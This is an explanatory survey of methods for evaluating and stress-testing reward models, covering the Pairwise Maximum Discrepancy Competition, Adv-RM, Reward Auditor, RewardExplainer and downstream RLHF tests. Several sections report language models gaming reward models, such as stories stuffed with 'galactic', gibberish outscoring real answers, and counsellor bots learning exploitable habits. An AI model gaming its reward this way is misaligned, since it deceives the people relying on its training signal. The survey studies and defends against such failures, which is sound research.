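Machine-learning researchers have long used disagreement between models to choose training data. In 1992 Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky described query by committee, in which a developer trains several models on the same labelled data, finds the unlabelled examples on which they disagree most, and has those labelled next. Labelling an example on which all the models agree would probably improve them little.

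Paul Christiano and colleagues applied a similar idea to reward models in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games and chose the clip with the better behaviour. To decide which pairs to show, the researchers trained several reward models, had each predict the human choice for many candidate pairs, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The results were mixed, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random.

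A MAD competition uses the new labels to evaluate the models without changing them, whereas training uses the labels to update the models, which should remove the disagreement.

### When the models are themselves judges

In a competition between language models, people judge the answers the models write, whereas a reward model only scores answers it is given. People can't say what score a single answer should get, so each test case has to be a pair of responses that both reward models score. Ma and colleagues' work on image quality is the closest precedent, because its models also output single numbers and people judged the images in pairs.

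When two reward models disagree about which of two responses is better, and one response is better, exactly one model is right, and a label shows which. The guacamole problem arises only when the two responses are equally good or equally bad.

This holds for disagreements about which answer is better, but reward models can also disagree about how much better it is. Suppose that, on a common scale, one model has a margin of +0.1 on a pair and another has a margin of +0.9. Their margins differ by 0.8, while margins of +0.2 and −0.2 differ by only 0.4. But the first two models both prefer the first answer, so any verdict makes them both right or both wrong. In PMDC, Luo and colleagues select pairs by the size of the difference between margins.

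## How the Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition works

A PMDC run starts with unlabelled prompts, which language models answer. The reward models then score the answers. For every two reward models, a program selects the response pairs on which their margins differ most, called contested pairs. An oracle judges which answer in each contested pair is better, and the reward model that preferred that answer gets a win. The run ends with a count of how often each reward model beat each of the others. Luo and colleagues ran this procedure on ten reward models, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the oracle.

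### The pool

The prompts come from six public tests of language models. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, HumanEval has short programming tasks, AlpacaEval has open-ended requests, and HellaSwag has texts for which the model must pick the most plausible continuation. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) has 817 questions in 38 categories that test whether language models repeat common human falsehoods.

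Most of these tests come with correct answers or programs that check responses, but PMDC uses only the prompts. The oracle chooses between answers whether or not the prompt has a correct one, so the pool can include both factual questions and open-ended requests, and Luo and colleagues can rewrite the prompts without making new answer keys.

The competition uses rewritten prompts to reduce contamination, the risk that a reward model has already trained on the test prompts. The rewriting method, instruction evolution, turns a prompt step by step into more varied and complex versions.

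The rewriting seems to have left at least one prompt unchanged. One of the paper's examples is "What are the wavelengths of light emitted by metals depending on their temperature?" The same question appears word for word on a page by Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, that shows a language model's answer to it. Another example, about an aggressive cat, still has HellaSwag's formatting labels. Old prompts do less harm in PMDC than in a fixed test set, because the answers are new and nobody has published the right choice between them. But a reward model may have been trained on preferences between other answers to the same prompt, which the rewriting should prevent.

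For each run, Luo and colleagues draw 1,000 prompts at random. Five language models, drawn at random from a set of 20, each write one answer to each prompt, for a total of 5,000 answers. The five answers to each prompt form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, so the pool contains 10,000 response pairs. At one point the paper describes the selection as running over 5,000 "QA pairs", but these are single answers with their prompts. The selection formula needs two answers, so it has to run over the 10,000 response pairs.

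The paper does not name the 20 language models, so readers can't tell how good the answers were or whether Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes judged its own.

### Ten reward models on one scale

Each of the ten reward models scores all 5,000 answers, which gives 50,000 scores.

| Reward model | Parameters | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | Skywork's first series, 2024 |
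| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | Skywork's first series, 2024 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | Skywork's second series, 2025 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | Skywork's second series, 2025 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Skywork's second series, 2025 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | Models a distribution of scores |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 8 billion | Models the uncertainty of its scores |
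| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 8 billion | Combines scores for several qualities |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 7 billion | Trained with a method meant to improve generalisation |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | About 0.4 billion | Released by OpenAssistant in 2023 |

Half of the ten models come from Skywork. The paper also counts the OpenAssistant model among Skywork's second series, apparently by mistake. None of the models was released after 2025.

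Since reward models score on different scales, Luo and colleagues rescale each model's scores before comparing them:

s′ = (s − min) / (max − min)

Here s is the original score, and min and max are this reward model's lowest and highest scores across all answers in the data. If a model's scores run from −10 to 30, a score of 10 becomes (10 + 10) / 40 = 0.5.

Subtracting one rescaled score from another cancels the minimum, so a rescaled margin is the original margin divided by the model's range. With a range of 40, a margin of 8 becomes 0.2. Multiplying all of the model's scores by ten would multiply both the margin and the range by ten, so the rescaled margin would still be 0.2. An arbitrary choice of units therefore no longer changes which pairs look contentious.

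However, the range depends only on the highest and lowest of the 5,000 scores. If one answer is gibberish and the model gives it −50, the range grows from 40 to 80 and every normalized margin between the other answers halves. The model still prefers the same answers, but its margins count for less in the comparison with other models.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a protocol for choosing training prompts on which several judges disagree. It sets the common scale using separate data, so the prompts being considered for selection cannot distort the scale, though outliers in the separate data still could. PMDC instead sets its scale using the same answers it selects from.

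### Selecting the contested pairs

For reward models A and B and a response pair with answers a1 and a2, the discrepancy is

D = |[sA(a1) − sA(a2)] − [sB(a1) − sB(a2)]|

where sA and sB are the rescaled scores. Each square bracket contains one model's margin, so D is the absolute difference between the two margins. It is 0 when the margins are equal. It reaches its maximum of 2 when A scores a1 at 1 and a2 at 0 and B does the reverse. Swapping the two answers flips the sign of both margins and leaves D unchanged.

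For each pair of reward models, the program computes D on all 10,000 response pairs and keeps the k pairs with the highest values. Luo and colleagues use k = 10 by default. Ten reward models form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so the oracle receives 45 × 10 = 450 contested response pairs.

The paper describes this as repeatedly picking the remaining response pair with the highest D. Sorting all the pairs once and taking the top ten would give the same result, because removing a pair does not change the D of any other. Feng and colleagues' competition between language models also picked one case at a time, but the order mattered there because a diversity term penalised prompts similar to those already chosen. PMDC has no such term, although three people worked on both papers.

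As a result, several of the ten contested pairs may come from the same odd score. Each answer is paired with the four other answers to its prompt, so if model A scores an answer far lower than B does, all four pairs may have a high D. Three such answers to different prompts could fill all ten places. The protocol in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reduces this risk by averaging the disagreement over all the answers to a prompt, so a single anomalous answer has less influence.

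The same response pair can also appear in several lists. If ArmoRM's margin on a pair is unlike the other reward models' margins, the pair may be among the top ten in all nine of ArmoRM's comparisons. The 450 contested pairs may therefore include repeats, and a wrong verdict on a repeated pair would affect several comparisons.

The size of the pool does not appear in the calculation of how many pairs the oracle has to judge. With N reward models, this number is k × N(N − 1) / 2. A pool a hundred times larger requires more computation but no more verdicts:

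| | 1,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Scores from ten reward models | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Response pairs | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Contested pairs at k = 10 | 450 | 450 |

The larger pool makes the selection more extreme: the ten contested pairs for two reward models are the top 0.001% of all response pairs instead of the top 0.1%. Adding reward models does increase the number of verdicts. Twenty models form 190 pairs of models, which would take 1,900 verdicts.

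### Light from hot metal

The question about hot metal shows the whole calculation. One answer (a1) reads like a physics textbook. It introduces blackbody radiation, gives Planck's law and Wien's law, and lists the peak wavelength at six temperatures. The other answer (a2) is written more for beginners. It opens with a short answer, explains what each formula means, and includes a table matching temperatures to colours such as "Faint, Dull Red Glow".

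| Reward model | Score of a1 | Score of a2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.021 | 0.694 | −0.673 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.389 | 0.292 | +0.097 |

D = |−0.673 − 0.097| = 0.770

ArmoRM preferred the beginners' answer and the Skywork model preferred the textbook answer. The oracle chose the beginners' answer, so ArmoRM got the win.

The Skywork model scored the two answers almost equally, and ArmoRM's margin makes up 87% of the discrepancy. But the size of the margins does not affect the count, so the Skywork model's loss is the same as if it had strongly preferred the textbook answer. Luo and colleagues write that its choice reveals a "systematic failure" to recognise good science teaching, but a margin of 0.097 on one pair is very weak evidence for that.

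In their commentary, they praise the beginners' answer for its structure and accessibility, and fault the textbook answer for opening with intimidating formulas. They do not mention that the textbook answer gives the wrong temperature at which metal starts to glow dull red. It puts this at about 1,227 °C, while the beginners' answer correctly says around 530 °C. Nobody can tell whether the error influenced the oracle, because the oracle gives no reasons.

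### From verdicts to wins

The oracle's instructions list seven criteria: accuracy, relevance, clarity, conciseness, depth, logic and practicality. The oracle sees the question and both answers and must return 1 or 2, without an explanation. According to the paper's main text, the oracle also sees the outputs of the two reward models, but the printed prompt does not include them. Leaving them out is the better design because the scores could influence the verdict.

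PMDC records a win only if exactly one of the two reward models prefers the answer the oracle chose. If both do, or neither does, the count stays the same.

The main text allows for cases in which the oracle can't decide, but the printed prompt doesn't offer a tie as an option. If the oracle has to choose, a contested pair produces a win only when the two reward models prefer different answers. One of them must then match the oracle, and that model wins. The oracle's choice therefore affects which model wins but not whether there is a win.

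The paper lists five contested pairs with their rescaled scores. The discrepancies and wins below follow from those scores. A positive margin means the reward model gave a1 the higher score.

| Prompt | Margins | D | Oracle's choice | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff | ArmoRM −0.149; Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B +0.588 | 0.737 | a2 | ArmoRM |
| A poem for Women's Day | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B +0.192; Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B −0.428 | 0.620 | a1 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B |
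| How to stop an aggressive cat | QRM-Gemma-2-27B −0.066; Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B +0.533 | 0.599 | a2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
| A use of AI in healthcare | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B −0.290; Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B +0.540 | 0.830 | a2 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
| Light from hot metal | ArmoRM −0.673; Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B +0.097 | 0.770 | a2 | ArmoRM |

A model from Skywork's second series loses all five, but Luo and colleagues picked these examples, so they are not a random sample.

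The paper's descriptions of two cases contradict its scores. In the cat case, the scores show that QRM slightly preferred a2, which gives QRM the win. According to the headings above the answers, QRM preferred a1 and the Skywork model preferred a2, which would give Skywork the win. According to the commentary, both models preferred a1, so neither would win. In the healthcare case, the headings swap the two models' preferences. The algorithm uses the scores, so these mistakes may not have affected the results, but they make the commentary unreliable about what the reward models preferred.

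The cat case also shows how small the difference between contested answers can be. The prompt is a multiple-choice question, and both answers give option D for similar reasons, so the oracle could only choose between them by their explanation and presentation.

Luo and colleagues add up the wins for each pair of reward models and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the totals, which gives the final ranking.

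### When both models prefer the same answer

Because D compares margins rather than choices, some contested pairs may be ones that can't produce a win.

If both models prefer the same answer, their rescaled margins have the same sign and neither is larger than 1 in size, so the discrepancy D can't exceed 1. If they prefer different answers, D is the sum of the two margins' sizes and can reach 2. A discrepancy above 1 therefore means the models prefer different answers. All five printed cases have discrepancies below 1, which alone doesn't rule out a shared preference.

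The paper does not report how often this happened, but its oracle agreement rates suggest that it was probably rare. A reward model's oracle agreement rate is the share of its contested pairs on which it prefers the answer that the oracle chose. If the two models preferred different answers on every contested pair, exactly one would agree with the oracle each time, and the ten rates would average 50%. The published rates average 49.9%. Pairs with a shared preference could be common only if the models were wrong together almost exactly as often as they were right together, which would be an odd coincidence.

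However, these rates probably do not come from a run with k = 10. Each reward model would then have 9 × 10 = 90 contested pairs, and one of the published rates, 74.8%, is impossible with 90 pairs (67 matches give 74.4% and 68 give 75.6%). All ten rates are possible with 900 pairs per model, which corresponds to k = 100. Luo and colleagues tested values of k up to 100, and they later trained a reward model on 4,500 judged pairs, which is 45 × 100. The published ranking may therefore be based on 4,500 verdicts, ten times the 450 that the paper emphasises.

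Other measures of disagreement avoid the problem. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) makes 45 pairwise comparisons between answers to each prompt, calculates the share on which two reward models prefer different answers, and averages that share over 300 prompts. This requires no common scale, and it never counts a pair as a disagreement when both models prefer the same answer. But it records only whether the models disagree on a pair, not how strongly, so it can't identify the ten strongest disagreements among thousands.

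An evaluator could combine the two measures by dropping every response pair on which both models prefer the same answer, then sorting the rest by D. Each verdict would then be a win for one of the two models. PMDC as published does not include this filter.

### Where the text and the algorithm differ

The paper's text and its printed algorithm describe different procedures. In the text, Luo and colleagues rescale the scores over the whole data set and select the contested pairs from the whole pool. In the algorithm, both steps are inside a loop that handles one prompt at a time.

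Taken literally, the algorithm keeps the top ten response pairs for each prompt, but each prompt has only ten, so it would keep them all. With 1,000 prompts and 45 pairs of reward models, the oracle would receive 450,000 contested pairs instead of 450.

The printed scores also support the version in the text. Rescaling scores within each prompt would give one of the five answers exactly 0 and another exactly 1 under every reward model. Pairs with a high discrepancy would then usually include a 0 or a 1, but none of the 20 scores printed with the five cases is either. So the loop in the algorithm is probably a mistake in the write-up, and the experiments probably followed the text.

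The original code would settle this, but the paper doesn't link to any code or data. As of early October 2026, there also seems to be no later version of the paper, no public code and no independent replication. The results therefore rest on Luo and colleagues' own runs, including five repeats with different random draws. Other researchers could rebuild most of the procedure, since the reward models and the six sources of prompts are public, but they would have to guess which 20 language models wrote the answers.

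## The case for generating test cases instead of selecting them

A pool contains only the answers its language models wrote. Luo and colleagues filled theirs with answers from ordinary language models, but in RLHF a reward model has to score answers from a language model that changes with every update. Supporters of generated tests argue that the weaknesses that matter most in training lie outside the pool, so evaluators have to search for them.

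In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short stories, with a reward model's score as the only guide. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, though a single such story in a pool would look harmless. The reward model's score kept rising, while the stories' score on a separate writing test peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8.

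A deliberate search can find much more extreme errors than selection can. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for high-scoring text without requiring it to mean anything. One of their targets was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2. In two versions of the experiment, 97.6% and 100% of the resulting gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens scored very low, so the reward model does not favour nonsense in general.

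No pool of ordinary answers would contain this text. Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model, so ordinary training might not produce it either.

### Training a language model to fool a reward model

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a search that stays closer to normal language. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low.

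Bukharin and colleagues first rescale both reward models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For an answer y to a prompt x, the language model then receives this reward:

R1(x, y) − λ · R2(x, y) if R1(x, y) > T(x)

R1(x, y) − C otherwise

R1 is the target's score and R2 is the other reward model's score. The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. C is a constant large enough that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12 in the experiments.

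The large weight λ on the other reward model's score keeps the search away from good answers, which PMDC's discrepancy does not do. Suppose the target reward model gives one answer a 4 and the other reward model gives it a 1, while a second answer gets 1 and −2. The gap is 3 both times, but the first answer is probably good, since both reward models score it above average. With λ = 10, the first answer gets 4 − 10 × 1 = −6, and the second gets 1 − 10 × (−2) = 21.

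A filter then keeps an answer only if the target scores it above T(x) and its R1 − λR2 is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. If R1 − λR2 were normally distributed for ordinary answers, about 2.5% of them would meet the second condition.

Bukharin and colleagues turn the remaining answers into training data by pairing each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the target scores above average. They label the ordinary answer as better without human review. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

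### Were the answers really bad?

These labels are correct only if strong disagreement is a sign of a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in an artificial setting, where they treated a larger reward model's score as the true quality. The correlation between their disagreement measure and quality was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. An evaluator who selects disagreements from a pool of ordinary answers therefore can't assume that the disputed answer is bad, and needs an oracle.

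An attack succeeds if the target scores the attacker's answer higher than the other one and the judge prefers the other one. In the artificial setting, with the larger reward model as judge, Adv-RM succeeded on 99% of training prompts and all test prompts. Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that had done well on the first RewardBench, using people and two language models as judges. They also tried ordinary overtraining, training a language model on the target's score for three times the duration that gave the best results.

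| Target | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Overtraining, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each answer, and they could rate the two answers as similar in quality. The language-model judges compared each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

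The faults in the answers differed between target models. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model rewarded answers without punctuation. The Skywork model came first in PMDC, so this search could still find bad answers that a model scored highly even though it had done well on contested pairs from an ordinary pool.

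People and the Llama 405B judge disagreed sharply about the attacks on the 70B Nemotron model. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks can fool language-model judges too. Llama 405B and the Nemotron model both come from the Llama family, so they may share some weaknesses.

The last column of the table complicates the argument for generated tests. Human judges found that ordinary overtraining produced successful attacks only about a fifth of the time. In the artificial setting, the overtrained model mostly wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore shows how badly a reward model can fail under a deliberate search for failures, not how often it fails in normal training.

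### What retraining changed

After two rounds of retraining, Adv-RM could no longer fool the new reward model. When Bukharin and colleagues used the retrained reward model for RLHF, the language model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the artificial setting, its peak quality was only slightly higher. The main benefit was that quality fell less afterwards.

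The retrained reward model scored 83.99 on the first RewardBench, barely above the conventional model's 83.29. A developer who looked only at that test would have had little reason to prefer the retrained model.

Adding far more than 1,000 attack pairs made the trained language model worse. Bukharin and colleagues think the reward model overfitted to the attacks because they were too similar. They also point out that the search misses bad answers that both reward models score highly, a limitation it shares with PMDC.

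### Altering answers that already have labels

Evaluators can also make new test cases by changing old ones. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts with labelled response pairs from RM-Bench, a fixed test set, and changes the prompts or answers in ten ways. It then tests whether a reward model becomes less confident in the correct answer.

Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry probability of the preferred answer. If a typo in the prompt reduces the reward margin from 2 to 1, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Pairwise accuracy would not change, because the preferred answer still scores higher.

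Some drops will happen by chance, so Zang and colleagues use a permutation test. Suppose four response pairs have drops of 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and −0.01, an average of 0.0675. If the change had no systematic effect, each drop could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Two of the 16 ways to assign the signs give an average at least this high, so the probability of such a result by chance is 12.5%, which is too high to rule chance out. With more pairs, a program draws random sets of signs instead of trying them all.

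The method also reports an effect size, the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, because a large test set can make even a tiny drop statistically significant. It tests ten changes, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Zang and colleagues therefore adjust the significance thresholds to limit the expected share of false alarms among the drops they report.

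The audit covered 26 models, including some general language models used as judges. The counts below are for chat questions and are derived from the published results.

| Change | Applied to | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| A random username at the end | Prompt | 12 |
| A random web link at the end | Prompt | 13 |
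| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| A longer, more detailed version | Answer | 4 |
| Markdown formatting | Answer | 9 |
| Synonyms for key words | Answer | 20 |
| Translation into another language | Answer | 22 |
| Translation, more detail and Markdown | Answer | 11 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that restyled answers do more damage than altered prompts. There was a significant drop in 66 of the 130 tests with altered answers, compared with 41 of the 130 with altered prompts. They write that 21 of the 26 models had problems with both kinds of change, but their table shows this for only 15. Another seven had problems only with altered answers.

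The difference between answers and prompts comes entirely from synonyms and plain translation. Without these two changes, 24 of 78 tests with altered answers (31%) showed a significant drop, about the same as for prompts (32%). Zang and colleagues write that the two changes "alter the semantic core" of an answer, but elsewhere they describe the restyled answers as equivalent in meaning. If a synonym makes a correct answer slightly wrong, a reward model's confidence in it should fall. Some of the drops may therefore be appropriate, and the altered pairs would have to be checked again to find out how many.

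A reward model that gave every answer the same score would also pass the audit, because its confidence would always be 0.5 and no change could reduce it. The audit is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

Four of the 26 models had no significant drop on chat questions. One was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which Adv-RM had fooled every time, according to the human judges. Evidently, a model that withstands everyday changes can still be fooled by a targeted search.

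Zang and colleagues also tested whether the audit predicts problems in training. They chose five reward models with low risk in the audit and five with high risk. They used each one to train two language models, one on clean data and one on data with altered prompts and restyled answers, and GPT-5 compared the two. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse the language model trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is encouraging, but choosing reward models from both ends of the scale tends to produce a higher correlation than choosing them at random.

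### Finding biases without a list

Reward Auditor tests only for the ten changes its developers thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose reasons why a reward model prefers one answer to another, and tests each reason by editing the answers.

One prompt asks why cattle can fly. The reward model scored one answer higher than another, and the proposed reason was that the higher-scoring answer responded directly before giving more context. To test this, a language model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring answer, and its score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The language model then removed the direct opening from the higher-scoring answer, and its score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. A proposed reason passes the test if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

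He and colleagues first train the explainer on reasons written by GPT-4o, then train it to prefer reasons that passed both tests over reasons that didn't. For the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, 48.4% of the best explainer's reasons passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% of reasons would pass.

To find biases, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept reasons that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, and GPT-5.5 combined these into six biases:

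- padding an answer with words that add little
- polished or technical language
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- covering topics beyond the question
- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows
- adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty

They then had GPT-4o add such features to the worse answers in existing response pairs, and kept a new pair only if a second call to GPT-4o confirmed that the original better answer was still better. This left between 528 and 811 new pairs for each of three reward models. They fine-tuned each reward model on its new pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they fine-tuned each reward model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The scores below are from RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking.

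| Reward model | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With bias pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The ordinary pairs alone accounted for 60% to 71% of each improvement. Knowing the biases helped by only 0.4 to 3.1 points more than additional preference data did. On JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability, one reward model gained 1.7 points and the other two lost 1.3 and 0.4.

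### New exploits after retraining

A better score on a test of known exploits doesn't show how well a reward model will perform in a new training run. Baldo and colleagues tested this directly by training a language model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model that had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. They measured quality with MindEval, which simulates counselling sessions and has a language model rate them from 1 to 6. When they trained on the reward model alone, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, while the score given by the reward model kept rising.

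In another run, a separate language model regularly read samples of the counsellor's replies and described bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. It found 20, including asking several questions at once and explaining at length why an exercise works.

Baldo and colleagues used these findings to build about 15,000 new response pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply had none of the 20 habits and a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected reply had at least one of the habits. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on held-out data was 78.61%, almost the same as the original model's 78.48%.

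Training the counsellor on the new reward model failed in the same way. Its MindEval score rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept climbing. The language model that looked for bad habits now found 15, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original 20.

Their published lists suggest more overlap than that. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both under the same title, and several other habits have close counterparts, such as restating the patient's words at length before asking a question. Retraining therefore doesn't seem to have removed all the old weaknesses. Other habits are clearly new, such as cold one- or two-word replies like "Night." Many of the original habits made replies longer, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to overvalue short replies.

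This result comes from a single task with private data and a private reward model, and other tasks may turn out differently. It is compatible with the success of Adv-RM. Bukharin and colleagues showed that their attack stopped working after two rounds and that RLHF stayed useful for longer. Neither finding means the reward model had no exploitable errors left.

A list of failures therefore records what one search found in one version of a reward model. Once developers have trained on the list, a good result on it is weak evidence that the new version is safe to optimise against, so they need to search again. The length of the list is also a poor way to compare reward models, because a short list can come from a good reward model or a weak search. The same caution applies to PMDC's contested pairs when developers use them for training.

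### Realism, cost and the need for an oracle

| Method | Source of the test answers | Main cost | What decides which answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMDC | Ordinary language models | 450 verdicts for ten reward models | An oracle |
| Adv-RM | A language model trained to fool the target | About 192 GPU-hours per attack | A second reward model |
| Reward Auditor | Changed versions of labelled pairs | Rewriting the test set in ten ways | The original labels |
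| RewardExplainer | Small edits to existing answers | About 3.5 GPU-hours of training per reward model, plus calls to commercial models | Human labels when finding biases, GPT-4o when making training pairs |

The most realistic method depends on how developers will use the reward model. In best-of-N, the candidates come from a language model that the reward model has not altered, so a pool of ordinary answers matches them well. During long reinforcement learning, however, the language model can develop patterns that are rare in any pool. Adv-RM can generate unusual answers, but they may not be the ones that normal training produces. Reward Auditor mostly uses ordinary changes, such as typing errors and translated answers.

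Comparing many reward models takes much less compute with PMDC than with Adv-RM. Attacking ten reward models with Adv-RM would take about 1,900 GPU-hours before anyone checked the results, whereas PMDC needs no training. Reward Auditor also takes little compute once the altered test set exists, since each additional reward model only has to score it.

Methods that generate test cases mostly replace the oracle with an assumption. Adv-RM assumes that an answer is bad if the second reward model scores it very low, but people failed to confirm this for about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models. Reward Auditor assumes that the old label still holds after a test case is changed. Checking either assumption takes the same kind of judgement that PMDC's oracle makes. That judgement can be easier, because an answer that merely repeats the prompt is obviously bad, while PMDC's oracle often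 has to choose between two reasonable answers.

Evaluators could combine the approaches by adding answers from several stages of an RLHF run to the pool, because PMDC's selection rule works on any answers the reward models can score. But a language model mainly learns to exploit the reward model used to train it, so a fair comparison of ten reward models would need answers from ten training runs, which would cost far more than the 450 verdicts.

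## The case for judging a reward model by the language model it produces

When Bukharin and colleagues retrained a reward model against attacks, its RewardBench score barely changed, and the improvement showed up only in training runs. Some researchers conclude that training runs are the real test. A developer needs a reward model only to get a good language model, so the reward model should be judged by its downstream performance, the quality of the answers it yields in training or in best-of-N. On this view, pairwise accuracy and a PMDC ranking are both proxies, and someone has to check whether they predict downstream performance. Luo and colleagues did not check this for PMDC.

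In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) checked a set of reward model tests, called Preference Proxy Evaluations, against the language models that the reward models produced. They trained one language model with each reward model and had people vote on the results.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues took 8,000 prompts, most of them from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each. Nine reward models scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became its preferred answer, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became its rejected one. All nine models used the same rank for a given prompt.

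They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without generating or scoring new answers during training. Only the choice of pairs differed across the nine copies.

Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine models with one another and with three unaltered Llama models, without knowing which was which. Their 12,190 votes gave each model a rating. The accuracy in the table is the share of pairs on which the reward model ranked a verifiably correct answer above an incorrect one, averaged over five tests.

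| Reward model | Accuracy | Rating of the trained model | Change from the untrained model (1178) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 61% | 1189 | +11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 | −5 |
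| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 | −6 |

Each rating is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the four lowest-ranked reward models, including PMDC's winner, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, left the language model's rating roughly unchanged. The differences are modest overall, since the 44-point gap between first and last means voters would prefer the best language model to the worst about 56% of the time.

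### Which measures predicted the votes

The best predictor of the final ratings was plain accuracy on 16,038 response pairs that Chatbot Arena users had already judged. Frick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between their tests and the final ratings. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to the prompt categories on which a reward model did worst. They suspect that a language model in training can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area, even if the reward model does well on average.

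Measures that pooled many judgements predicted the outcome poorly. Each reward model's choices imply a ranking of the 20 language models that wrote the answers, and agreement between that ranking and the human one had almost no correlation with the outcome. Errors on single pairs tend to average out in such a ranking, but training uses the individual pairs, errors included. Athene-RM-70B, for example, ordered the 20 models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.93, although it agreed with people on only 67% of the pairs.

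Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the resulting language models. This may not hold for reward models in general, because Frick and colleagues had chosen ones that already scored well on the benchmark. Among models with similar scores, small differences may reflect overfitting more than skill.

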